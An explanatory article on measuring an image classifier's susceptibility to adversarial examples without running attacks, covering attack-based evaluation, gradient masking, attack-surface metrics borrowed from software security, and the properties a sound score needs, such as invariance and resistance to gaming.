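# Scoring a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial manipulation without running attacks

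## What does it mean to measure a classifier's weakness without attacking it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for photographs, or "spam" or "not spam" for emails. Small, deliberate changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a different answer. Researchers call an input changed in this way an *adversarial example*. The usual way to measure how vulnerable a classifier is to such changes is to attack it by running a program that searches for adversarial examples and counting how often it succeeds.

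The alternative is to compute a number, called a *susceptibility score*, from the classifier's own weights, gradients, output probabilities, or layout of internal features, without searching for inputs that fool it. Ideally, the score would track the classifier's *maximum potential susceptibility*, the worst result that any permitted manipulation could produce, whether or not a known attack achieves it. Both attacks and scores here concern manipulation of inputs after training. Poisoned training data and stolen models are different problems that need different measures.

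### Logits, norms and the nearest flip

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a vector of $d$ numbers (for an image, its pixel values) and returns $K$ numbers called *logits*, one per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Most classifiers then turn the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax formula, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which keeps their order and so doesn't change the prediction. The *logit margin* is the predicted class's logit minus the next-highest logit. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where this margin is zero because two classes tie for the highest logit.

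A norm defines the size of a change, and so what counts as a "small change." The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. A *threat model* specifies a norm and a *perturbation budget* ε, the largest change the adversary may make. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define it as the set of all valid inputs within distance ε of the original. If the classifier gets the original right, an adversarial example is any input in that set that it gets wrong. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each pixel value may shift by up to about 3% of its range. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for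 robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers choose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same for every input within them.

An input's *minimum distortion* is the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer on it. Suppose an input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, the logit of class A is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, and the logit of class B is always 12. The decision boundary is then a straight line through $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. The input $(3, 2)$ lies above it, with logits 17 and 12, so the classifier answers A with a margin of 5. The nearest point on the line is $(2.4, 1.2)$, at distance 1, and any further step in that direction gives B. So the minimum distortion in ℓ2 is 1. In ℓ∞ it is about 0.71, because the adversary can lower both coordinates at once and only the larger change counts. In ℓ1, which adds the changes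 together, it is 1.25, and the smallest change alters only $x_2$. The classifier's weakness at a point therefore depends on the norm used to measure it.

The picture is easy because the margin falls at a constant rate, at most 5 units per unit of ℓ2 distance, so a margin of 5 cannot reach zero within a distance of less than 1. That maximum rate is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input, over all inputs (global) or near one input (local). In a neural network, the boundary bends, the rate varies from place to place, and the input has thousands of coordinates. Test-set results are usually summarized by *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly, without missing any adversarial example, is NP-hard even for single-layer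 networks, which means that every known method can take impractically long as the problem grows.

### Why attacks can only flatter

Starting from the earlier point $(3, 2)$, a crude attack that can only lower $x_1$ crosses the line at $x_1 = 4/3$, a distance of 1.67. This adversarial example proves that the minimum distortion is at most 1.67, but the true minimum is 1. A second, cruder attack can only raise the coordinates, so it moves away from the line and never finds an adversarial example. Its failure proves nothing about the boundary, which is still one unit from the starting point.

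In any number of dimensions, an attack that succeeds at distance $d$ gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and an attack that fails gives no bound. Attack-based scores can therefore err only by making the model look stronger than it is. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) pointed out that defenders need a lower bound to guarantee security, meaning a distance below which no manipulation works, while attacks give only an upper bound.

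Weak attacks can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model whose inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A stronger set of attacks reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 18.5%. The benchmark's maintainers then ran one of those attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one, which reduced it to 7.4%.

Common attacks can miss adversarial examples partly because of how they search. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular of them, repeatedly steps in the direction in which the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce) rises fastest, then pulls the result back inside the budget. It finds that direction from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input coordinate. Croce and Hein examined a model whose logits were so widely spread that the computer rounded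 almost every entry of the gradient to zero, and PGD failed. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, PGD began to find the adversarial examples it had missed. This condition, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them, is called *gradient masking*.

### Current practice and its price

The field has responded by standardising on a strong attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third minimises the change needed to cause a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and Hein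 tested more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences and explicitly did not claim that it was the ultimate attack.

It is still the default in late 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, across four combinations of dataset and threat model. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The second figure is an upper bound on the model's robustness, for the reason already given. The leaderboard also excludes models that have zero gradients,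 randomised outputs, or an internal optimisation loop, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. It issues a warning when Square Attack reduces accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient-based attacks do, a sign that the gradients may be misleading.

This evaluation took Croce and colleagues between 1.6 and 15.1 hours per model on a single V100 graphics processor. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they cut the test set to 5,000 images to keep evaluation feasible. Robust models tend to take longer, since the inputs that resist must go through all four attacks. Researchers with less computing power trim the procedure. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops one of the four attacks and shortens the others. Weakening the attacks can only raise the measured accuracies, and here they come out about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

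In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough recent attempt to tighten the ceiling. They run a pool of attacks that search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision on each input, rather than testing whether a flip exists within one budget. They then keep the best result and plot robust accuracy against every value of ε. Their largest ensemble uses 12,000 queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one, while AutoAttack uses up to 7,566. On one ImageNet model, under an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, robust accuracy is 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the ensemble. At the standard budgets, the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on 29 of 30 models in ℓ2 but on only 13 of 30 in ℓ∞, where AutoAttack's methods have been tuned for years.

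The curves from Scionis and colleagues also show that a model's rank can change substantially with the perturbation budget. When they varied ε under ℓ2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The norm matters just as much, since the model that ranks first under ℓ∞ falls into the bottom half under each of the other norms they tried.

Scionis and colleagues also propose saving computation by first attacking a new candidate with a 4,000-query ensemble. They would discard it if its curve already lies below that of an established model tested with 12,000 queries, since more queries can only lower the candidate's curve. This reasoning holds for the candidate, but the established model's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness. An attack outside the pool might lower it further, so comparing the two curves cannot prove which model is weaker.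 The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

### What "from the model alone" can mean

Papers often advertise scores that avoid running attacks as "attack-independent", but the term has at least three different meanings.

In the strictest sense, measuring a classifier's weakness without attacking it means computing a score from its weights alone. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, trace this approach to Szegedy's 2013 calculation of a Lipschitz constant for each layer of a network. This calculation requires the model file but no test images. However, a Lipschitz constant is a rate, and converting it to a distance requires an input and the margin at that input.

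More often a score uses the weights together with gradients or probabilities at sample inputs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library from IBM, has an example called loss sensitivity. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define it as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)\rVert_2,$$

the average length of the loss gradient over a test set, and they call it attack-independent. So it is, but the formula calls for test inputs $x_i$ and their correct labels $y_i$. The same library offers "empirical robustness", which does need an attack: it averages the relative size of the successful changes, and inputs that the attack failed to break simply drop out of the average.

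Other scores summarise the network's internal features over a dataset. The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) of Song and colleagues passes natural test samples through the network and records the feature vectors near its output. It groups these vectors by the network's predicted class, then compares how tightly each group clusters with how far apart the groups lie. RDI therefore needs test samples, but no labels or adversarial examples. It is appealing because it is fast, taking an average of 4.4 seconds per model, against 133 seconds for a PGD attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, computes RDI on 500 samples to screen models before the attacks begin.

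"Attack-free" and "data-free" are therefore separate properties, and most published scores have only the first. A buyer who receives a model file without data can compute only a score that uses the weights alone. A score computed from 500 clean photographs describes the network at or around those photographs, but an adversary can start from any other input.

### Bound, estimate, correlate

What a score needs as input is one matter, and what its value entitles a defender to believe is another. The strongest result is a *certified bound*, a proved limit that no attack within the threat model can beat. The two-dimensional example already contains one. If the margin at $x$ is $m(x)$ and its Lipschitz constant is $L$, then a change of size $s$ lowers the margin by at most $Ls$, so no change smaller than $m(x)/L$ can flip the answer. Together with any successful attack at distance $d$, this brackets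 the truth:

$$\frac{m(x)}{L} \;\le\; \text{minimum distortion} \;\le\; d.$$

With the exact constant, 5, the left side is 1 and the bound is tight. Someone who could prove only that $L$ is at most 10 would get 0.5, a valid but pessimistic bound. The usual complaint about certified bounds on real networks is that they are too pessimistic. Croce and colleagues exclude them from their leaderboard because they often underestimate robustness significantly, especially when certification played no part in training.

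An *estimate* of a bound relies on sampling instead of proof, so, as Goodfellow pointed out, it is not itself a bound. CLEVER, a well-known example, measures gradients at random points near an input and extrapolates from them to estimate the steepest gradient in that region. If the sample misses a steep patch, the estimated $L$ comes out too small and the safe distance too large, so the estimate can make the model look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack does.

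A *correlate* is a score that tends to rise with measured robustness but does not give a distance. RDI, for example, runs from −1 to 1, and nobody can read from a value of 0.6 how far a pixel must move. Song and colleagues compared six or seven networks on each of five image datasets and found that RDI rose with measured robustness, so it could be quite useful for sorting models quickly. But they measured robustness with fairly light attacks. On CIFAR-10 they ran PGD for 10 iterations, while AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks run for 100. If their attacks missed a weakness, a score that agrees perfectly with their measurements could miss it too.

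## Where did the idea of a defender's vulnerability score come from?

Software companies had a similar problem about a decade before researchers began to study adversarial examples in neural networks. Companies that spent heavily on security wanted to know whether a new version of their software was safer than the old one, preferably before anyone broke into it. They usually counted the bugs that programmers had found and the times that a product appeared in public vulnerability bulletins. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing objected to both measures. A bug count omits undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an intruder will use, and gives trivial and disastrous bugs equal weight. A bulletin count ignores how a particular machine is set up, which may determine whether an intruder can exploit a published flaw.

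They instead counted opportunities for attack, meaning features of a running system that intruders tend to use, whether or not those features have a known flaw.

### Counting the ways into Windows

Michael Howard, who worked in Microsoft's security unit, had listed 17 such features of Windows, including open network sockets, enabled guest accounts, services running with administrator rights, and files that every user fully controls. Pincus and Wing added three more, all involving scripts and add-on programs that run inside the browser and the mail program. Each instance of a feature on a machine adds a weight to a total called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. An open socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, a channel that outsiders generally can't reach over the internet, adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it is a default service and 0.9 if it runs as administrator.

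Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3. Windows 2000, which came with the web server switched on, scored 342.2. When Howard and colleagues followed Microsoft's security checklists, which involve disabling services and removing unneeded accounts, the NT 4.0 score fell to 395.4 and the Windows 2000 score to 305.1. Windows Server 2003 scored well below its predecessors, and switching on its web server raised the score only slightly.

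The evidence that these numbers reflected real vulnerability was anecdotal. The worms Code Red and Nimda were far more dangerous to NT 4.0 machines with the web server than to those without it, and machines set up according to the checklists escaped Code Red. The drop in score after the checklists were applied is weaker evidence, because the checklists remove many of the things the quotient counts.

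Howard and colleagues set two rules for using the quotient. First, the measure is relative, so an analyst may call system A more secure than system B with respect to a fixed list of features, but may not say that A "has" a security of 342. Second, the two systems must be similar. They should face the same threat model and ideally be versions of one product. Howard and colleagues thought it would be "a big mistake" to compare Windows with Linux this way, because the features to count and the threat models both differ.

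They also distrusted the total score. Suppose one machine has many instances of one feature and none of another, while a second machine has the reverse. With equal weights their totals match, although their weaknesses are quite different. Comparing the machines feature by feature avoids this problem. A low score may also reflect only the default settings, in which case it will rise once the owner turns on more features.

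### Weighing damage against effort

Howard's features and weights came from intuition and the history of attacks on Windows. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan, Wing and colleagues, 2007) replaced his list of features with a definition that applies to any program. An intruder has to send data into the program or get data out of it, using three kinds of resource. *Methods* are the program's functions that receive data from outside or send data out. *Channels* are the connections, such as sockets, over which the intruder reaches the program. *Untrusted data items* are lasting objects, such as files, that both the program and an outsider can use. The attack surface consists of the set of methods $M$, the set of channels $C$ and the set of data items $I$.

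Each resource then gets a ratio of the damage that an intruder could do with it to the effort of gaining access to it. The measurement is three sums:

$$\left\langle\; \sum_{m \in M} \frac{\text{damage}(m)}{\text{effort}(m)},\;\; \sum_{c \in C} \frac{\text{damage}(c)}{\text{effort}(c)},\;\; \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\text{damage}(i)}{\text{effort}(i)} \;\right\rangle$$

A method's damage value depends on the privilege it runs with, because an intruder who takes over the method gains that privilege. Its effort value depends on the access rights needed to reach it. Manadhata and colleagues assigned a damage value of 5 to methods running as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine, and 3 to methods running as an ordinary logged-in user. They assigned an effort value of 1 to methods open to anyone and 3 to methods behind a login. A root method therefore adds 5 to the first sum if anyone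 can reach it, or 1.67 if it is behind a login.

They measured two IMAP servers, which give users access to their email, and two FTP servers, which transfer files.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus IMAP 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

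These are the published totals, but the published counts and weights add up to 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's. The corrected totals don't change either ranking.

Of the two mail servers, Cyrus has the smaller attack surface in methods and data items, while Courier has the smaller one in channels, because Cyrus opens an extra socket through which users edit their mail filters. Manadhata and colleagues kept the three sums separate. They advised buyers to choose Cyrus if they feared an intruder gaining higher privileges on the host, and Courier if they worried about open channels. They followed Howard's two rules but broadened "similar" slightly to include rival products that do the same job.

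The rankings can depend on the weights, which the analyst chooses. To find out how much, Manadhata and colleagues varied the gap between successive privilege levels, and between successive levels of access rights, from 1 to 20. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD's methods scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD's scored 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD's scored higher, at 1785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1672.1. Courier scored higher than Cyrus under almost every choice because it has many more methods that exchange data with the outside. They recommended medium gaps for privilege and medium or large gaps for access rights, so that both influence the result. This is a reasonable way to balance the formula, but it isn't based on which servers intruders actually break into.

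The measurements also had gaps. Manadhata and colleagues had no tool to trace how data passes between methods inside a program, so they missed most of the methods that receive outside data indirectly. They found channels and files by watching the programs run, which can miss any that a program opens only later. Both gaps make the attack surface look smaller than it is, just as testing with a weak attack understates a classifier's vulnerability.

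### Did a smaller surface mean fewer break-ins?

Manadhata and colleagues first tested their assumptions by surveying twenty experienced Linux administrators. 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure, and 85% agreed about data items. Fewer (70%) agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely an attacker is to use a resource, and 20% disagreed. Only 45% agreed that a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates potential damage, so the survey was inconclusive on that point.

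They then examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. These gave 202 observations, because many bulletins covered several flaws or rated one flaw differently for different versions of Windows. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft's severity rating tended to rise with the method's privilege (regression coefficient 0.948) and to fall as the required access rights grew (−0.584). Both results were highly statistically significant.

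This is decent support for the ingredients of the formula, but some of the agreement is built in because Microsoft rates severity by a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are close to damage and effort. Neither test shows that a server with a smaller total suffers fewer successful attacks. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated the totals for particular servers, and they left the comparison with real attacks to future work. Their evidence at the time was anecdotal. For example, the Sasser worm exploited a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP, but it did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators.

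Heumann, Keller and Türpe make the main criticism in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*. If two systems are otherwise equal and face equal attackers, the one with the smaller attack surface is only *statistically* expected to be less vulnerable. Code quality, security mechanisms and user behaviour also affect security, and they may hide the correlation altogether in real deployments because nobody can hold them constant there. Manadhata and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that the size of a system's attack surface does not necessarily indicate how many flaws it has.

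Such a score can be coarse. Heumann and colleagues' metric for web applications combines 22 components into one value between 0 and 60.79. It gave 16.98 to two document-management systems from different companies and 16.83 to a research group's mostly static website. Heumann and colleagues explained that the metric mainly reflects which technologies a site uses and largely ignores its size and complexity.

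### From servers to classifiers

Part of this approach carries over quite well to classifiers. Manadhata and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on the system's design, makes no assumptions about the attacker's skill, and covers undiscovered flaws. A defender trying to find a classifier's maximum potential susceptibility wants much the same kind of measure.

Counting the ways into a system, however, does not help to compare image classifiers. Each has essentially one, the image, and anyone who can submit an image can change every pixel of it. A count would therefore give the same score to every classifier that takes images of the same size. Classifiers differ in how much their outputs shift when the image changes slightly, so the nearest equivalent of damage divided by effort is the change in the logits divided by the size of the perturbation. The Lipschitz constant is the upper limit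 of that ratio.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, arrived at a predictive score after devising an attack on LeNet, a small neural network that they trained to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The attack first computes how each class's output changes with each pixel. From these derivatives it builds a *saliency map* $S(x,t)$, which gives every pixel of the image $x$ a value for a target class $t$. The value is positive only if brightening the pixel raises the output for $t$ and lowers the combined output for all other classes. The attack brightens the most promising pair of pixels, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network classifies the image as $t$ or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. It succeeded in 97.10% of cases, and successful attacks changed an average of 4.02%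 of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

Some changes of digit took more work than others. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into something else, for example, while 1 and 7 were hard to reach as targets. Papernot and colleagues summarised this in a *hardness* measure for each pair of digits, the area under the curve of average distortion against success rate. Computing it meant running the attack at nine different distortion limits, with 9,000 adversarial examples for each. They pointed out that a defender would be better served by a measure that predicts hardness beforehand, ideally for a single input. They proposed the *adversarial distance*:

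$$A(x,t) \;=\; 1 - \frac{\text{number of features } i \text{ with } S(x,t)[i] > 0}{M}$$

$M$ is the total number of input features, which for these images is the number of pixels. The score is the share of pixels that don't help the attacker at the first step. If 196 of the 784 pixels are useful, $A$ is 0.75, and a value near 1 means that the image should be hard to turn into $t$. Computing the score requires the network's weights and an input, but no adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues also tried more complicated estimators, including some built on second derivatives, and decided that this simple count was accurate enough.

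For a whole network $F$ they suggested the smallest value over all inputs and targets,

$$R(F) = \min_{(x,t)} A(x,t),$$

computed on a set of samples large enough to represent the possible inputs, such as the training set. This is recognisably a defender's score, with one number for the model that reflects its weakest point. They left open whether an average would work better than a minimum.

The evidence for it was thin. Papernot and colleagues averaged the adversarial distance for each pair of digits over 1,000 images, counting pairs of pixels instead of single ones. They displayed the results as a shaded grid that looks similar to the grid of hardness values, but this is only a comparison by eye, and the prediction relies on the same saliency map that guides the attack. The experiment also used only one network, so it could not test whether $R(F)$ ranks two networks correctly.

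The name "distance" is also misleading, because the formula counts the directions that help an attacker, not how far the attacker has to go. In the earlier two-dimensional classifier, class A has the logit $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and class B always has 12, so lowering either coordinate makes B more probable at every point. Papernot and colleagues have a second version of the saliency map for attacks that lower features, and under that version both coordinates count as useful. The adversarial distance to B is then 0, the most vulnerable value possible, both at $(3, 2)$, which is one unit from the decision boundary, and at $(300, 200)$, which is about 338 units away. Under the version for attacks that raise features, both points score 1, the least vulnerable value possible.

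Gradient masking makes the score even more misleading. If the computer rounds the derivatives to zero, as happened in Croce and Hein's test of PGD, the gradients carry no information, so no pixel counts as useful and every input gets the best possible score, 1.

### An attack surface for classifiers

Matthew Bradley proposed an attack-surface metric for classifiers, meant for the people who defend them. The metric first appeared in a two-page workshop paper, *A Metric for Machine Learning Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples* (Bradley and Xu, 2021). Bradley gave a fuller account in a doctoral dissertation of the same title, supervised by Xu (Bradley, 2022). In the dissertation, Bradley argues that anyone responsible for a critical machine-learning system needs to know how it will behave under attack, and that there is very little research on such a metric.

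In the dissertation's abstract, Bradley describes the metric as a basic definition of a model's attack surface that makes the model's behaviour under attack "generally" predictable. It draws on earlier findings about attacks and on the strengths and shortcomings of various defences. The abstract does not state the definition itself or give a formula.

According to the abstract, Bradley used six models in the test: three neural networks and three support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between classes. Each of the three datasets consisted of random clusters of points in a plane, so every input was a pair of numbers. Bradley trained the models on each dataset to get versions of the same architecture with different attack surfaces. The attack was PGD with line search, which tries different step lengths along the chosen direction instead of using a fixed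 one. Bradley ran it with a range of perturbation budgets and recorded how each model performed at each budget.

The metric passed a small trial on artificial data against a single attack, which Bradley fairly calls a "limited validation". The abstract gives no figure for how closely the predictions matched the results.

One advantage of testing in a plane is that the right answer is easy to compute. A researcher can run the classifier on a fine grid of points, plot the decision boundary, and measure the minimum distortion for any input almost exactly. Any adversarial example that PGD misses will be visible in the plot. For a support vector machine with a straight boundary, the minimum distortion is exactly the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Researchers can rule out a metric that fails under these conditions before using computing time to test it on photographs.

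Passing is much less informative, because the plane leaves out most of what makes image classifiers fragile. Suppose a classifier's margin depends on each of its $d$ inputs with the same weight $w$. An adversary who may shift every input by $\varepsilon$ can then lower the margin by $\varepsilon w d$. That is $2\varepsilon w$ in the plane, but $3{,}072\,\varepsilon w$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. Tiny changes across thousands of inputs can therefore add up to a large change in the margin, which cannot happen with only two inputs. A metric might also rely on a calculation that is easy in two dimensions but infeasible in three thousand.

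The way Bradley produced the different attack surfaces raises another problem. Versions of the same architecture differed because they were trained on different clusters. Clusters that lie close together leave little room for a boundary, so any classifier trained on them will probably be easy to attack. A score that measured only the gap between the clusters might therefore have predicted the results well. Such a score wouldn't help a defender who has to choose between two models trained for the same task on the same data, as is usually the case, because the gap is identical for both. The comparison also includes few models. With one architecture trained on three datasets, a random score would still rank the three versions correctly one time in six.

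## What properties should such a score have?

Researchers have stated several requirements that would expose weaknesses like those of the adversarial distance. Three others are inferences from how existing scores behave: a score should have a stated threat model, be tight enough to tell models apart, and be hard to game.

### Err on the safe side, without relying on an attack

Most importantly, if a score is wrong, it should overstate the model's susceptibility, because, as Goodfellow points out, security needs a lower bound on the minimum distortion. Suppose the minimum distortion, the smallest change that flips an answer, has size 1. A reported distance of 0.5 may lead a defender to spend money hardening a model that didn't need it. A reported distance of 2 may lead the defender to deploy the model believing that changes of size 1.5 are harmless.

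*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced CLEVER, adds that a measure of a model's intrinsic robustness should not depend on any attack method. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. One of its digit classifiers used defensive distillation, a defence that makes the loss gradients vanish. Another used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Under 30 steps of PGD, the distilled network kept an accuracy of 97.1% and the adversarially trained one 92.3%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which doesn't use the standard training loss, the distilled network fell to 0.0% and the other only to 90.3%. A score based on PGD alone would have wrongly ranked the distilled network as more robust.

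Comparing classifiers by attacking them also takes many experiments. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University points out in *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) that a complete comparison of $k$ algorithms under $m$ manipulations takes $k \times m$ experiments. Comparing ten classifiers under fifty attacks takes 500, and each new attack adds ten more.

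### Name the threat model

A score should state which changes to the input it covers, because the ranking of two models can depend on the largest change allowed (the budget, ε). *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) defines two statistics for a given ε. *Adversarial frequency* is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε. *Adversarial severity* is the average distance from those inputs to their nearest adversarial example, so a smaller distance is worse.

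Buyers need to know the distortion budget, ε, behind a score, because it can change how two networks compare. For example, network A's answer might flip on 60% of inputs, always at a distance of about 19, while network B's flips on only 10%, but at a distance of 2. At ε = 20, which the 2016 paper used for pixel values from 0 to 255, A has the worse frequency and B the worse severity. At ε = 10, A's frequency drops to zero and B's stays at 10%, so B is the more vulnerable network. Scores that estimate the minimum distortion don't need a budget, but they should still state the norm used to measure it.

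### Ignore changes that make no difference

A score should stay the same when someone rewrites a network without altering its decisions. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) calls this property *invariance* and lists it alongside sensitivity to real changes in robustness and ease of computation. Two small examples show how easily a score can lack invariance.

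In the earlier two-dimensional classifier, the margin at $(3, 2)$ and its Lipschitz constant are both 5, so their ratio, the certified distance, is 1. Now multiply both logits by 10. The higher logit is still the higher one at every input, so no decision changes. The margin and the Lipschitz constant both rise to 50:

$$\frac{m(x)}{L} = \frac{5}{5} = \frac{50}{50} = 1.$$

Multiplying a classifier's logits by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten but leaves its prediction on every input unchanged. A score that reported only the Lipschitz constant would make the rescaled classifier look ten times as susceptible, while the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant would correctly stay the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a small Lipschitz constant alone is no evidence of security, because dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz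 constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness.

The ratio also stays the same under rescaling when $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the full logit vector instead of the margin. For this case, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives a certified distance of $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$ for ℓ2 and $m(x)/(2L)$ for ℓ∞, with $L$ measured in the same norm. The factors of $\sqrt{2}$ and 2 account for the predicted class's logit falling while its rival's rises.

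Scores built on probabilities can err in the opposite direction. At $(3, 2)$, softmax gives class A a probability of 0.993 before the multiplication. Afterwards, the probability is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ below 1. IBM's toolbox calculates loss sensitivity by averaging the length of the loss gradient. With the standard cross-entropy loss, that length falls from 0.033 to about $10^{-20}$ at this point. This makes the classifier look almost immune, although its decision boundary hasn't moved.

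The other example leaves even the logits alone. Consider a network that computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity. Multiply the first hidden neuron's input weight by 10 and its output weight by 1/10:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

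If $x_1$ is positive, the neuron now produces $10x_1$ and the second matrix turns it back into $x_1$. If $x_1$ is negative, the result is still zero. The network computes the same function, but the spectral norm of $W_1$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, has gone from 1 to 10. The spectral norm of $W_2$ is still 1 because its other entry hasn't changed. The product of the two norms, a common upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, therefore rises from 1 to 10. A factor of 1,000 would have raised it to 1,000. The bound stays valid, but the distance it certifies shrinks even though the function hasn't changed.

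*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of measures that avoid this problem. The simplest *path-norm* multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output and adds up the absolute values of the results. In the example, the two routes with nonzero weights contribute $10 \times 1/10 = 1$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$, so the path-norm is 2 before and after the rescaling. Path-norms also give Lipschitz bounds, and computing one takes only a single pass through the network. The toolkit covers many image networks but not attention, the central mechanism of transformers.

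In a later paper, *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024), Gonon and colleagues study how a network's output responds to changes in its weights. They write that a good bound should ideally be invariant to such rescalings and easy to compute. These aims can conflict, because taking the smallest value over all equivalent rescalings would make a bound invariant, but that value may be difficult to find.

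### Make the score hard to game

Invariance matters most when somebody has a reason to improve the score, such as a vendor whose customers compare scores. Yu and colleagues' own metric can be inflated by a trivial edit. The metric is the inverse of the largest divergence between a network's output distributions before and after a permitted change, so a higher score means a more robust network. With ordinary softmax probabilities, one undefended network scored 0.96 and its adversarially trained counterpart scored 39.6. When Yu and colleagues divided the undefended network's final-layer weights and biases by 100, its score rose to 1,677.8, about 42 times the defended network's score.

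They fixed this by dividing the logits by their largest absolute value, adding 1 to each, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With this normalisation, the undefended network scored between 57.9 and 59.5 under all three scalings, and the defended one between 177.4 and 183.1.

Adding the same constant to every logit can also inflate the normalised score. This changes neither the decisions nor the softmax probabilities, but it makes the normalised values nearly equal everywhere, so the divergence shrinks. In the two-dimensional classifier, with an ℓ2 budget of 1, adding 1,000 to both logits raises the normalised score at $(3, 2)$ from about 317 to about 1.3 million. The score can overstate robustness even if nobody shifts the logits, because Yu and colleagues search for the largest divergence by gradient ascent, which can miss the worst change just as PGD can.

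Estimates based on sampled gradients can be manipulated too, because Goodfellow showed that a rounding step which barely affects a model can hide its gradients from CLEVER. A certified bound is much harder to abuse, because the guarantee holds whether a vendor raises the bound by finding a better proof or by making the network safer. Developers can therefore use such a bound as a training target. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a 2018 method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that adjusts the class margins during training according to the Lipschitz constant. Training against an unproved estimate is riskier, because the network may learn to improve the estimate without becoming safer.

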